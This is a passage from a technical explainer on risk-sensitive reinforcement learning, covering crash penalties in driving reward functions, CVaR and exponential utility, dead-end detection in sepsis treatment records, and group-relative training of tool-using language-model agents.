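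The other two functions passed this test but had very lenient indifference points. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The human estimate multiplies that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37 to account for alcohol. Even the strictest function's indifference point allowed crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager's rate. Police reports miss minor crashes, so the comparison somewhat overstates how lenient the functions are, but missing reports are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. One of the nine functions came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

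The indifference point does not predict how often a trained agent will crash, because an agent with a small crash penalty still drives safely when doing so does not lower its reward. The penalty matters when the safer action is slower, as it often is in traffic.

Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded driving habits, such as staying near the centre of the lane, instead of only outcomes. Such rewards can backfire. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of these papers were among the ten studied closely, and none of the eight discussed whether the extra rewards changed the best policy. (Potential-based shaping, described in the previous section, would have left it unchanged.)

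All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. This may help explain why the crash penalties were small, because a large penalty can teach an unskilled agent not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the final penalty by real-world standards, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to that value, much as MacGlashan and colleagues did for their walking robot.

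One proposal is to express all rewards in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip is worth $10 and deaths are the only cost, a risk-neutral car should make the trip only if the risk of a death is below about one in 1.2 million.

Practice does not seem to have changed much. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) cite a dozen papers that use a single, manually chosen crash penalty, which is the same for a low-speed bump as for a high-speed collision with a pedestrian. One alternative they describe multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed. If v is in metres per second, a crash at 10 m/s counts 67 times as much as one at 1 m/s. They also recommend a continuous penalty for risky situations, such as a short time to collision. This would alert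 the agent earlier, but it resembles the extra rewards that Knox and colleagues warn about.

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a driving system that also has a lenient crash penalty. The system receives 50 for reaching its destination and −50 for a collision. With these two rewards alone, a car that crashed on every second trip and completed the rest would break even. The system has other rewards, but it relies mainly on a risk-averse score and a separate safety filter to prevent crashes.

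### Three risk-averse scores

A designer can also keep the reward and change how the agent scores uncertain returns. The oldest of the three methods described here is exponential utility, which Howard and Matheson applied to Markov decision processes in 1972. The score of a random return G is

−(1/b) ln E[e^(−bG)]

where b > 0 sets how cautious the agent is. The term e^(−bG) grows quickly as the return falls, so bad outcomes have a large influence on its average. The logarithm converts the result back into units of reward. When b is small, the score is close to the mean minus b/2 times the variance.

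Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) changed the learning update instead. Their agent multiplies each temporal-difference error by 1 − κ if it is positive and by 1 + κ if it is negative. With κ = 0.5, bad surprises count three times as much as good ones. For the risky action in the running example with c = 0, the estimate m settles where the two balance:

0.9 × 0.5 × (6 − m) = 0.1 × 1.5 × m

This gives m = 4.5 instead of the true mean of 5.4. An ordinary agent would learn the same value if the action failed 25% of the time instead of 10%.

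Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, showed that both methods belong to a family of scores that apply a utility function to the difference between an outcome and a reference value. They derived a form of Q-learning for this family and proved that it converges. In a sequential investment task, their algorithm described people's choices significantly better than risk-neutral Q-learning did.

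The third method is to choose actions by CVaR, which an agent can calculate by averaging the lowest fraction α of its learned quantiles. With 32 equally weighted quantiles and α = 0.25, it averages the lowest eight. IQN draws its random quantile levels from 0 to α instead of from 0 to 1.

In the running example, each score acts like an average with a higher failure rate:

| Score | Equivalent failure rate | Penalty above which the agent chooses the safe action |
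|---|---|---|
| Average | 10% | 14 |
| Exponential utility, b = 0.1 | 13% at c = 0, 25% at c = 14 | 5.7 |
| Unequal weighting, κ = 0.5 | 25% | 2 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 20% | 4 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 40% | None needed |

Exponential utility is the only one of these criteria whose equivalent failure rate depends on the penalty, because it gives extra weight to severe losses. Its parameter b also depends on the units of reward. A designer who multiplies all rewards by ten must divide b by ten to keep the same choices, but can leave κ and α unchanged.

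### When a penalty and a risk-averse score choose alike

If an action pays S on success and −c on failure, and the failure probability q is at most α, its CVaR is

S − q(S + c)/α

The mean is the same expression without the division by α, so choosing by CVaR has the same effect as multiplying the gap between success and failure by 1/α. With α = 0.2, the running example's agent treats a failure with no penalty as if it had a penalty of 24, so it chooses the safe action.

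Using CVaR at level α multiplies the highest crash risk the agent will accept by α. With rewards of 10 and −100, CVaR at α = 0.1 lowers that risk from 9% to 0.9%. With rewards of 50 and −50, CVaR at α = 0.25 lowers it from 50% to 12.5%, which is what a risk-neutral agent would accept if the crash penalty were 350. CVaR at the usual levels therefore cannot make up for a crash penalty that is thousands of times too small.

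A penalty and a risk-averse score can also lead to different choices:

| Action | Average, c = 0 | Average, c = 20 | CVaR at α = 0.2, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pays 6, fails 10% of the time | 5.4 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Pays 1 or 9 with equal probability | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Pays 6, fails 20% of the time | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pays 6, fails 50% of the time | 3 | −7 | 0 |

If only the first two actions are available, an agent chooses the safe one under either the penalty or CVaR. The third action never fails, so the penalty does not affect it, and a risk-neutral agent prefers it to the safe action. An agent that uses CVaR rejects it because half of its returns are low. A designer can use a penalty to prevent one specific event, or CVaR to avoid low returns of any kind.

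The last two actions show a weakness of CVaR. Once failures fill the worst fifth of outcomes, more failures do not change the score, so the agent has no reason to prefer a 20% risk to a 50% risk. This can matter when every available action is dangerous.

### A truck at a blind intersection

In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) tested CVaR on a simulated 12-metre truck that had to cross an intersection without seeing all the approaching traffic. Once a second, the agent chose to stop, keep its speed or go. It received a reward of 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or a near miss, and the discount factor was 0.95. The cars did not react to the truck, which made collisions more common and differences between policies easier to measure. Each result is an average over five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

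In sparse traffic, the risk-neutral IQN agent drove through at full speed unless it saw a car. It collided in 10.8% of episodes, and episodes lasted 15.8 seconds on average. The agent trained with CVaR at α = 0.5 approached slowly enough to stop. It collided in 0.1% of episodes, but episodes lasted 24.0 seconds on average.

A rough calculation explains the difference. Suppose that every episode lasts its average time, that collisions happen at the end, and that there are no near misses. Discounting then reduces a reward of 10 to about 4.4 for the fast policy and 2.9 for the slow one:

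| Policy | Average return | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Slow | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Under the same assumptions, a risk-neutral agent would also prefer the slow policy if the collision penalty were above about 22. In one test example, both agents' learned distributions assigned a small probability to a collision, so the risk-neutral agent's estimates included the risk it took.

In denser traffic, lower values of α again meant fewer collisions and longer crossing times. Hoel and colleagues compared this method with a simpler rule, in which a risk-neutral agent stops before the intersection if it still can when the standard deviation of its predicted return exceeds a threshold.

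| Method | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| IQN, risk-neutral | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| IQN, α = 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| IQN, α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| Stop if spread exceeds 3.0 | 0.5% | 34.7 s |
| Stop if spread exceeds 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| Stop if spread exceeds 1.0 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |

The stopping rule did at least as well as CVaR, and at a collision rate of 0.2% it was about six seconds faster. However, it depends on having a safe fallback, which a car already in the middle of an intersection may not have.

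They also tested agents with traffic faster than any in training, a case of epistemic uncertainty. As the top speed of the other cars rose from 15 to 25 m/s, an ensemble agent collided much more often. Stopping when the networks disagreed too much reduced collisions to almost zero, but more episodes ran out of time. The full method, EQN, combines the ensemble with learned quantiles. In the dense traffic used for training, with thresholds on both kinds of uncertainty, it had a collision rate of 0.0% and a crossing time of 48.9 seconds.

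### Driving and navigation systems from late 2026

Li and colleagues' system also combines quantiles with an ensemble. Each of five critics predicts 32 quantiles, and the agent chooses its steering and acceleration based on the average CVaR at α = 0.25. A safety filter then finds the action closest to that choice that keeps enough distance from other vehicles and the road edge. The filter becomes stricter as the critics' uncertainty rises.

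The tests used simulated intersections without traffic lights. A violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules, and a frozen episode is one that runs out of time because the car makes too little progress.

| Version | Success | Violations | Frozen | Violations in dense left turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble version of Soft Actor-Critic | 78.9% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 28.5% |
| Quantiles and CVaR, no filter | 89.4% | 10.1% | 0.1% | 15.5% |
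| Filter with fixed strictness | 9.2% | 4.6% | 86.2% | 3.4% |
| Full system | 92.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 7.9% |

The car with the fixed filter had few violations because it barely moved. Adjusting the filter to the uncertainty avoided most of this freezing. In ordinary traffic, the filter removed slightly more violations than switching to quantiles and CVaR did.

The first two rows don't isolate the effect of CVaR, because learning a distribution can help even an agent that chooses actions by their average return. In the same tests, Soft Actor-Critic had a violation rate of 21.1%, compared with 14.6% for a distributional version. A separate experiment that varied α gives more direct evidence. The risk-neutral setting, α = 1, led to more violations, while very low values made the car freeze in ordinary situations.

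The uncertainty measure includes the variance within the worst quarter of predicted returns. This variance has the weakness described in the section on the windy ledge. If the critics all predict a crash throughout that quarter, the measured uncertainty is low and the filter becomes looser.

Low values of α did more harm in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, November 2026). Zhang, Chang and colleagues simulated a boat that had to avoid obstacles while currents it could not observe pushed it off course. They compared IQN with their own method, PAIQN, which changes both training and the final choice of actions.

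During training, PAIQN gives random weights to the quantiles each time it scores the actions. This leads the agent to try actions that suit many attitudes to risk. The weights become more equal as training goes on, so the learned values approach ordinary averages.

After training, PAIQN scores each action by the lowest weighted average of its return quantiles that is possible with weights within a fixed distance ρ of equal. The weight on a quantile with value z is then proportional to e^(−λz), where λ depends on ρ. The same exponential weighting underlies exponential utility. With the boat's setting, ρ = 0.005, the agent would treat the running example's 10% failure rate as about 13%, whereas with CVaR at α = 0.25 it would treat it as 40%.

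The table shows the success rates in the hardest of three settings, over 150 test layouts:

| How the trained agent chooses | IQN training | PAIQN training |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 43.3% | 82.7% |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| Average | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| Worst-case weights | Not tested | 86.7% |

With α = 0.25, the PAIQN boat hit an obstacle or left the permitted area in 90.7% of episodes, so extreme caution made it less safe. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to CVaR ignoring three quarters of the distribution. If the worst quarter looks like a collision whichever way the boat turns, the agent cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones, as in the last two rows of the earlier action table. In the easiest setting, its few successful trips averaged 146 seconds, compared with 34 when it chose by the mean, which suggests indecision. Errors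 in the learned tails, like those in the small Atari games, could make this worse.

Most of the improvement came from the change in training. PAIQN training raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points when both agents chose actions by the average. Choosing with the worst-case weights added another 4 points, or six successes in 150 layouts. In a second test, with an indoor drone, the weights raised success only from 84.0% to 84.3%. The drone was almost risk-neutral because it used ρ = 0.0001, which would treat a 10% failure rate as about 10.4%.

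### Why choosing afresh can miss the best plan

The agents above that choose actions by CVaR recalculate it at every step, so they may not follow the plan with the best CVaR measured from the start, even if their learned distributions are exact.

Suppose a coin toss comes before the choice in the running example, with c = 0 and no discounting. On heads, the agent receives 6 and the task ends. On tails, it receives nothing and chooses between the safe action and the risky one. With α = 0.2, the scores are:

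| Action on tails | CVaR before the coin toss | CVaR after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 4 |
| Risky | 4.5 | 3 |

Before the toss, a plan to take the risky action has a 5% chance of failing, so failures make up a quarter of the worst fifth of outcomes, and the CVaR is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. After tails, the chance of failure is 10%, so failures make up half of the worst fifth. An agent that recalculates CVaR at that point chooses the safe action and abandons the better plan.

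This is a failure of time consistency. Time consistency roughly means that a decision that is optimal at a later step should be part of the optimal plan at an earlier one (Xia, 2020, *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance*). The ordinary average has this property (see the first section), but CVaR does not.

One way to restore consistency is to redefine the goal. *Dynamic* CVaR applies CVaR at every step to the reward plus the CVaR of what follows, while *static* CVaR applies it once, to the total return. As *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains, the best policy for dynamic CVaR depends only on the current state. The number is harder to interpret, however, because it can be higher or lower than the static one:

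| Task, α = 0.5 | Static CVaR | Dynamic CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Three-state chain from the first section | 2.75 | 3.07 |
| Two coin tosses, each paying 0 or 4 | 2 | 0 |

In the chain, the dynamic score is too optimistic. It considers the worst half of the outcomes at each step separately, but failures over three steps add up to 27% of all outcomes. With the coin tosses, it assumes both go badly, which happens only a quarter of the time.

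Exponential utility avoids the problem when there is no discounting. Because e^(−b(r + G)) equals e^(−br) × e^(−bG), a reward r already received multiplies the average of e^(−bG) by the same factor for every action, whatever the later return G, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. An agent can therefore plan backwards one step at a time and still maximize the expected utility of the total return.

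Psychologists face the same choice of definitions when they model people. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) fitted CVaR to people's choices in a well-known two-step task and found substantial risk aversion. Earlier analyses had attributed it to a tendency to repeat choices. Gagne and Dayan also presented time-consistent alternatives to the measure they had fitted.

### Adding the reward so far to the state

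An agent can instead optimize static CVaR by tracking how much of a target return it still has to earn. The first section gave CVaR as the largest value, over all targets η, of η minus 1/α times the average shortfall below η. Bäuerle and Ott (2011) used this formula to plan over several steps. The agent fixes a target at the start and adds the remaining target s to its state. After each reward r, s becomes (s − r)/γ. Minimizing the average shortfall at the end is then an ordinary risk-neutral problem.

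In the coin-toss example, an agent with a target of 6 still needs 6 after tails. The safe action always falls short by 2, whereas the risky action falls short by 6 a tenth of the time, or by 0.6 on average. The agent therefore takes the risky action, which is the right choice under the best plan.

The method alternates between finding the best policy for a target and resetting the target to the α-quantile of that policy's returns. Starting from a target of 6, it keeps choosing the risky action, which has a CVaR of 4.5. Starting from a target of 4, it chooses the safe action because that action has no shortfall. The safe action's α-quantile is also 4, so the target doesn't change and the method stops with a CVaR of 4. In this example, a search therefore has to try more than one starting target.

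In a second example, the best action depends on the reward the agent has already received. The coin toss pays 10 or nothing, the agent chooses between the safe and risky actions after either result, and α = 0.1. With a target of 4, an agent that has received nothing takes the safe action to avoid a shortfall. An agent that has received 10 has already passed the target, so it can take the risky action for its higher average. This policy has a CVaR of 4 and an average return of 9.7. Always choosing the safe action gives the same CVaR but an average return of 9.0. An agent that recalculates CVaR after the toss always chooses the safe action.

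In driving tasks where most of the reward comes at the end, the reward so far may be nearly the same on every visit to a state, so remembering it makes little difference. The agent can still choose wrongly by recalculating CVaR, as in the first coin-toss example, where there was only one way to reach the choice.

The larger state makes learning slower, because the agent may have to experience the same transition with many different targets. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), Lim and Malik proposed a way to reduce this slowdown. Their agent learns one return distribution for each state and action, as QR-DQN does. It sets its first target to the α-quantile of its first action's return distribution, then updates the target after each reward. It uses the learned distributions to calculate each action's average shortfall from the target, and chooses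 actions by this shortfall both when acting and in the learning update.

Lim and Malik also proved that the usual method, choosing by CVaR at each step, can miss the best policy for both static and dynamic CVaR, even when that policy needs no memory. They proved a more limited result for their own method. If there is a single best policy and it needs no memory, an agent that already has the correct distributions will follow it. Under a further condition, their update leaves those distributions unchanged. They left open whether learning reaches these distributions from other starting points, although it did in simple examples.

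If the best policy needs memory, one distribution for each action may not be enough. In the second coin-toss example, the returns after the toss depend on whether the agent has already received 10, so a single distribution for the state where it chooses cannot describe both cases.

*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) raises three objections to Lim and Malik's method: it lacks a convergence proof, it works only for CVaR, and its target comes from a learned distribution that may be wrong. The last objection is particularly important for rare crashes, because an agent that has not learned about the tail can start with the wrong target and keep that error throughout the task. The paper proposes an alternative, TQL, which has a convergence guarantee and supports other risk measures, and reports that it did better than their method in experiments.

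## Reading values as probabilities of death in sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. It affects over 1.7 million adults a year in the United States and accounts for more than a third of hospital deaths, according to *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026). In intensive care, doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. An agent must learn which doses to give from hospital records, because learning by trial and error on patients would be unethical. Among patients who look alike in these records and received the same doses, some lived and others died.

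### A reward that turns values into probabilities

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, chose a reward that makes the agent's values easy to interpret. Death gives −1, every other transition gives 0, and there is no discounting. The return is then −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. If the probability of death is p, the value is

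p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 0 = −p

Q-learning assumes the best available action at every later step, so −Q(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a. The probability of death under the care patients actually receive can be higher.

The Bellman equation builds this number from the possible next states. One of them may be a dead end, which Fatemi and colleagues define as a state from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do. Here is an invented example for one treatment:

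| Result of the next step | Probability | Lowest chance of death from there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Dead end | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Still ill, but treatable | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Recovery | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.27, so the treatment's value is −0.27.

Discounting makes this interpretation invalid. With γ = 0.9, a patient who is certain to die on the tenth step has a value of −0.9⁹, or −0.39, the same as a patient with a 39% chance of dying on the next step. Dead ends no longer have a value of −1, and the agent gains by delaying a death that it cannot prevent.

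Without discounting, a reward of +1 for survival changes the value to (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, from which p can still be calculated. With γ = 0.9, the value alone no longer determines p, because 0.39 could mean either certain recovery on the tenth step or a 31% chance of death on the next.

Rewards for intermediate signs of health can correlate poorly with mortality. *medR* (2026), a study of reward design for clinical agents, finds this for a course-of-treatment reward used alone. An agent with several rewards can also accept more deaths in exchange for more of another reward. For this reason, Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against representing absolute medical prohibitions only as large negative rewards. Potential-based shaping is a safer way to reward intermediate signs of health. Without discounting, it subtracts Φ(s) from the value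 of state s, so adding Φ(s) back restores minus the probability of death.

### A second network and a limit on treatments

Fatemi and colleagues train a second network with a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. Its value is the highest achievable probability of recovery. Every episode ends in either death or recovery, so if both networks' values were exact, the second network's output would always equal the first's plus one, making the second network redundant.

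Because trained networks make errors, a treatment or state is flagged only if both networks indicate danger. This prevents some false alarms but does not correct errors that the networks share. Taking the maximum over noisy estimates tends to inflate values, as in roulette. When this happens, the first network understates the risk of death and the second overstates the chance of recovery.

The values also limit how often a policy may choose each treatment:

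probability of choosing a in s ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

Here Q comes from the death network. If a treatment leads to immediate death or a dead end with probability 0.8, its value is at most −0.8, so the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the rule limits treatments in this way at every level of risk.

The limit is weak where a safer alternative exists. A policy could still choose the treatment in the table 73% of the time, even if another treatment carried no risk. In a dead end, every limit is zero, but the doctor has to do something, even if only wait, so no policy can satisfy the rule.

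### What the flags found

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to MIMIC-III, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. They used the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The records cover 44 variables in four-hour steps. Fluids and vasopressors each have five dose levels, which gives 25 possible treatments.

A red flag requires a value of −0.25 or lower from the death network and 0.75 or lower from the recovery network. A looser yellow flag uses −0.15 and 0.85. The table shows the share of test patients with a red flag at different times before the end of their records:

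| Hours before the end | Treatment flagged: died | Treatment flagged: survived | State flagged: died | State flagged: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

The test group contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. Four hours before the end, about 62 of those who died and 8 of those who survived were in states with a red flag, so nearly nine in ten patients with a red flag died. But 78% of the patients who died had no red flag at that point, and about 60% had no flag of either colour.

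A red flag is much weaker evidence than the term "dead end" suggests, because its threshold corresponds to a 25% chance of death, not certainty. A flagged state can also still have a good treatment available, because the method flags states using the median value of the 25 treatments. It does not use the highest value because that may come from a treatment the records barely cover. Fatemi and colleagues caution that red flags do not identify mathematical dead ends with full precision.

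The training procedure also distorts the probabilities. Deaths are rare, so each batch adds two transitions that end in death to 62 ordinary ones. Patients have between 3 and 18 steps each, so deaths appear in training roughly two to seven times as often as in the records. Frank and colleagues corrected for this kind of oversampling with importance weights, but Fatemi and colleagues report no such correction. If a treatment is followed by death on the next step 10% of the time and those deaths appear five times as often in training, the network learns a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%.

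### What a learned distribution can add

When the return can only be −1 (death) or 0 (survival), its mean is −p, where p is the probability of death, and this determines the whole distribution. The variance is p(1 − p), so a treatment with a 10% chance of death has a value of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The CVaR at level α is −p/α if p is below α, and −1 otherwise. Knowing the exact return distribution would therefore add no information about risk beyond what the value already gives.

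In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) nevertheless got better results by learning the distribution of returns. They replaced both networks with IQN and compared CVaR, instead of the mean, with the thresholds. They also added the penalty from Conservative Q-learning, which holds down the values of treatments that are rare in the records. On 6,188 patients from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database, their method gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average.

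Part of this lead comes from giving more warnings. With thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, a CVaR flag corresponds to a death probability of at least α/2 if the distributions are exact. Lowering α therefore lowers the threshold:

| Method | Nominal threshold for p | Deaths never flagged | Survivors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, using the mean | 15% | 59% | 11% |
| New, α = 1 | 50% | 42% | 16% |
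| New, α = 0.5 | 25% | 23% | 34% |
| New, α = 0.25 | 12.5% | 14% | 51% |
| New, α = 0.1 | 5% | 9% | 70% |

At α = 0.1 the new method misses few deaths, but it also flags most of the patients who survive. A fairer comparison uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as being at higher risk than one who survived:

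| | Mean only | Learned distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No conservative penalty | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Conservative penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 |

Either change greatly improves the original method, but once the penalty is in place, learning the distribution adds only 0.022. The extra accuracy may come from better training of the network, as with the Atari agents, since it cannot come from knowing the spread of a two-outcome return.

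The learned numbers also seem too pessimistic. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, so at least half of the flagged patients should die if the estimates are accurate. The percentages in the table imply that about 97 flagged patients died and 175 survived, a death rate of 36%. Some of the gap could exist because doctors usually chose better treatments than the median. Killian and colleagues also oversampled deaths, which makes the estimates more pessimistic, as does the conservative penalty.

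A distribution is more useful when outcomes have many levels. In *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Marrero (2026) plan treatment for high blood pressure and measure results in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. They group patients by cardiovascular risk and use the patient with the highest expected return in each group as a reference. Their algorithm then pulls the other patients' return distributions towards the reference. It improved the number and consistency of quality-adjusted life years compared with other reinforcement learning methods. However, choosing the highest estimate as the reference could introduce the selection error seen in roulette if that patient's estimate is high partly by luck.

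### Chance and lack of data in patient records

In *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (2021), Festor and colleagues applied UA-DQN, the two-network method from the windy ledge example, to sepsis treatment. Their agent chose among 25 treatments in each of 752 patient states. A doctor might prepare for a bad outcome when aleatoric uncertainty is high, and ignore the agent's advice when epistemic uncertainty is high.

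The epistemic estimate fell as the number of visits to a state rose, as it should. The study was a proof of concept and did not test either estimate against patient outcomes. A reward of −1 for death would allow one such test without a simulator. The aleatoric variance should then equal p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability of death, and a researcher could compare p with the death rate among similar patients.

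*SAFER* (2025) combines several kinds of patient data and aims to control the uncertainty in its treatment recommendations, with a statistical guarantee at a level the user sets.

### When sicker patients get different treatment

The main objection to all these methods is that a treatment may not have caused the death rate recorded among the patients who received it. Doctors see things that the records omit, and they treat sicker patients differently. Hidden severity looks like chance to the agent, as the unseen warning light did in the first section. But it also influences which treatment the patient receives, so it is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome.

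In this invented example, half the patients are severely ill, but the records do not show which half:

| Patients | Death rate, strong treatment | Death rate, weak treatment | Share given strong treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Mildly ill | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| All, as recorded | 25% | 16% | 50% |
| All, if everyone had the same treatment | 17.5% | 25% | – |

The strong treatment helps both groups, but the agent learns a value of −0.25 for it and −0.16 for the weak one, so it would give the strong treatment a red flag. This happens because, as *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes, selecting the records with a given treatment also changes the mix of hidden conditions among the patients.

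More data does not correct the wrong value. The epistemic uncertainty would shrink to zero around it, and the aleatoric estimate would correctly describe the spread of the recorded outcomes. Conservative Q-learning does not correct it either, because both treatments are common in the records. Zhao argues that conservative methods in general limit guesses beyond the data but cannot recover a causal effect that the data does not identify. Researchers also cannot test for the problem directly, because offline data cannot verify the absence of hidden confounders, as *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) notes.

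Fatemi and colleagues reply that the patients who died were not inherently different. They compared 74 patients who died with 77 who survived, aligning their records at the first flag. Before the flag, the two groups had similar learned values and similar SOFA scores, a standard measure of organ failure, but they diverged afterwards. Treatments with better values had been available, and doctors had sharply increased doses 4 to 8 hours before the flag.

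This makes a large recorded difference between the groups unlikely, but it does not rule out an unrecorded one. The learned values are also weak evidence, because they come from the model in question. The rise in doses would be expected if doctors had noticed a deterioration before the model detected it.

The definition of death in the data includes cases in which doctors disconnected life support or a patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors and families usually stop treatment in a certain state, the agent learns that patients die there and may classify it as a dead end, even if continued treatment would have saved some of them.

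Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments and present their method as an early warning for doctors. This is a reasonable reply for flags on states, because a warning can be useful if it predicts who will die under usual care, whatever the reason. Flags on treatments need more than prediction, since advice to avoid a treatment assumes that avoiding it would lower the risk.

A study of stroke treatment shows how confounding can pass for progress. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained agents on records from 44,894 patients in South Korea to choose drugs that prevent blood clots. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, with one point on the seven-level disability scale worth about 0.17. Rhee then estimated how much better the agent's policy was than the doctors':

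| Reward | Estimated advantage | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, plus a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability, minus the level predicted before treatment | 0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and deterioration, both minus predictions | 0.0025 | 0.291 |

The failure penalty made the advantage look larger and more certain. Most of the advantage disappeared after subtracting what a model could predict using each patient's condition before treatment. Both policies treat the same patients, so this subtraction would not change the difference between the two policies if the evaluation were exact. The drop suggests that the evaluation had counted differences in severity as an effect of treatment.

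The 95% interval for the first estimate, 0.0001 to 0.014, includes the adjusted figures. The adjustment may remove up to 27% of a real effect, but correcting for this would raise the last figure only to about 0.0034. In an analysis of outcomes after one year, the advantage similarly fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

Researchers can also use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much a hidden difference could matter. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it as a complement to other methods. Researchers assume a limit on the influence of hidden factors, then calculate the range of values that fits the records. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) presents an efficient way to estimate the tightest such range and to find the policy with the best guaranteed value.

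In the example above, hidden severity changes the odds of receiving the strong treatment by a factor of four in either direction. If the researcher allows for a factor of four, the death rate could be from 16% to 53% if everyone received the strong treatment, and from 10% to 40% if everyone received the weak one. These ranges overlap, so the researcher cannot tell from the records which treatment is better. If the researcher allows for a factor of only 1.2, the ranges narrow to 23% to 28% and 15% to 18%. The weak treatment then wrongly appears better, and neither range contains the true death rate for its treatment.

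## Language-model agents whose tools fail at random

A language-model agent carries out tasks by writing text and calling tools, such as a search engine or a company's order database. Tools sometimes time out or return old data, whatever the agent does. One common training method replaces the learned value estimate with a comparison between attempts, but these random failures can distort that comparison too.

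### A group average instead of a value

In group-relative training, the agent attempts the same task several times, often eight. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The best-known version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

The group average serves as a value estimate, indicating how much reward to expect on the task, without requiring a second network. But it comes from only a few attempts, so one unlucky attempt changes every advantage in the group.

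Suppose four of eight attempts at the running example take the safe action and four take the risky one, with c = 14. If no risky attempt fails, the average is 5, so each risky attempt has an advantage of +1 and each safe one has −1. If one fails, the average drops to 2.5. The failed attempt then has an advantage of −16.5, the other risky attempts have +3.5 and the safe ones have +1.5. The advantages of the four risky attempts sum to +4 in the first case and −6 in the second. Over many groups this sum averages zero, which is correct because the two actions have the same value.

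GRPO also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which puts different tasks on the same scale. This can hide the size of a rare penalty. The table gives the average total advantage of the four risky attempts:

| Penalty c | Value of risky action minus safe action | Total without division | Total with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0 | +2.1 |
| 20 | −0.6 | −1.2 | +2.1 |
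| 1,000 | −98.6 | −197.2 | +1.9 |

About 66% of these groups contain no failure. In those groups, rewards differ by only 2, so dividing by the small spread magnifies the advantage of the risky action. A failure widens the spread, so dividing by it shrinks the loss. An agent trained this way would learn to take the risky action even at c = 1,000, much as reward clipping hid large penalties from the Atari agents.

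### The luck share

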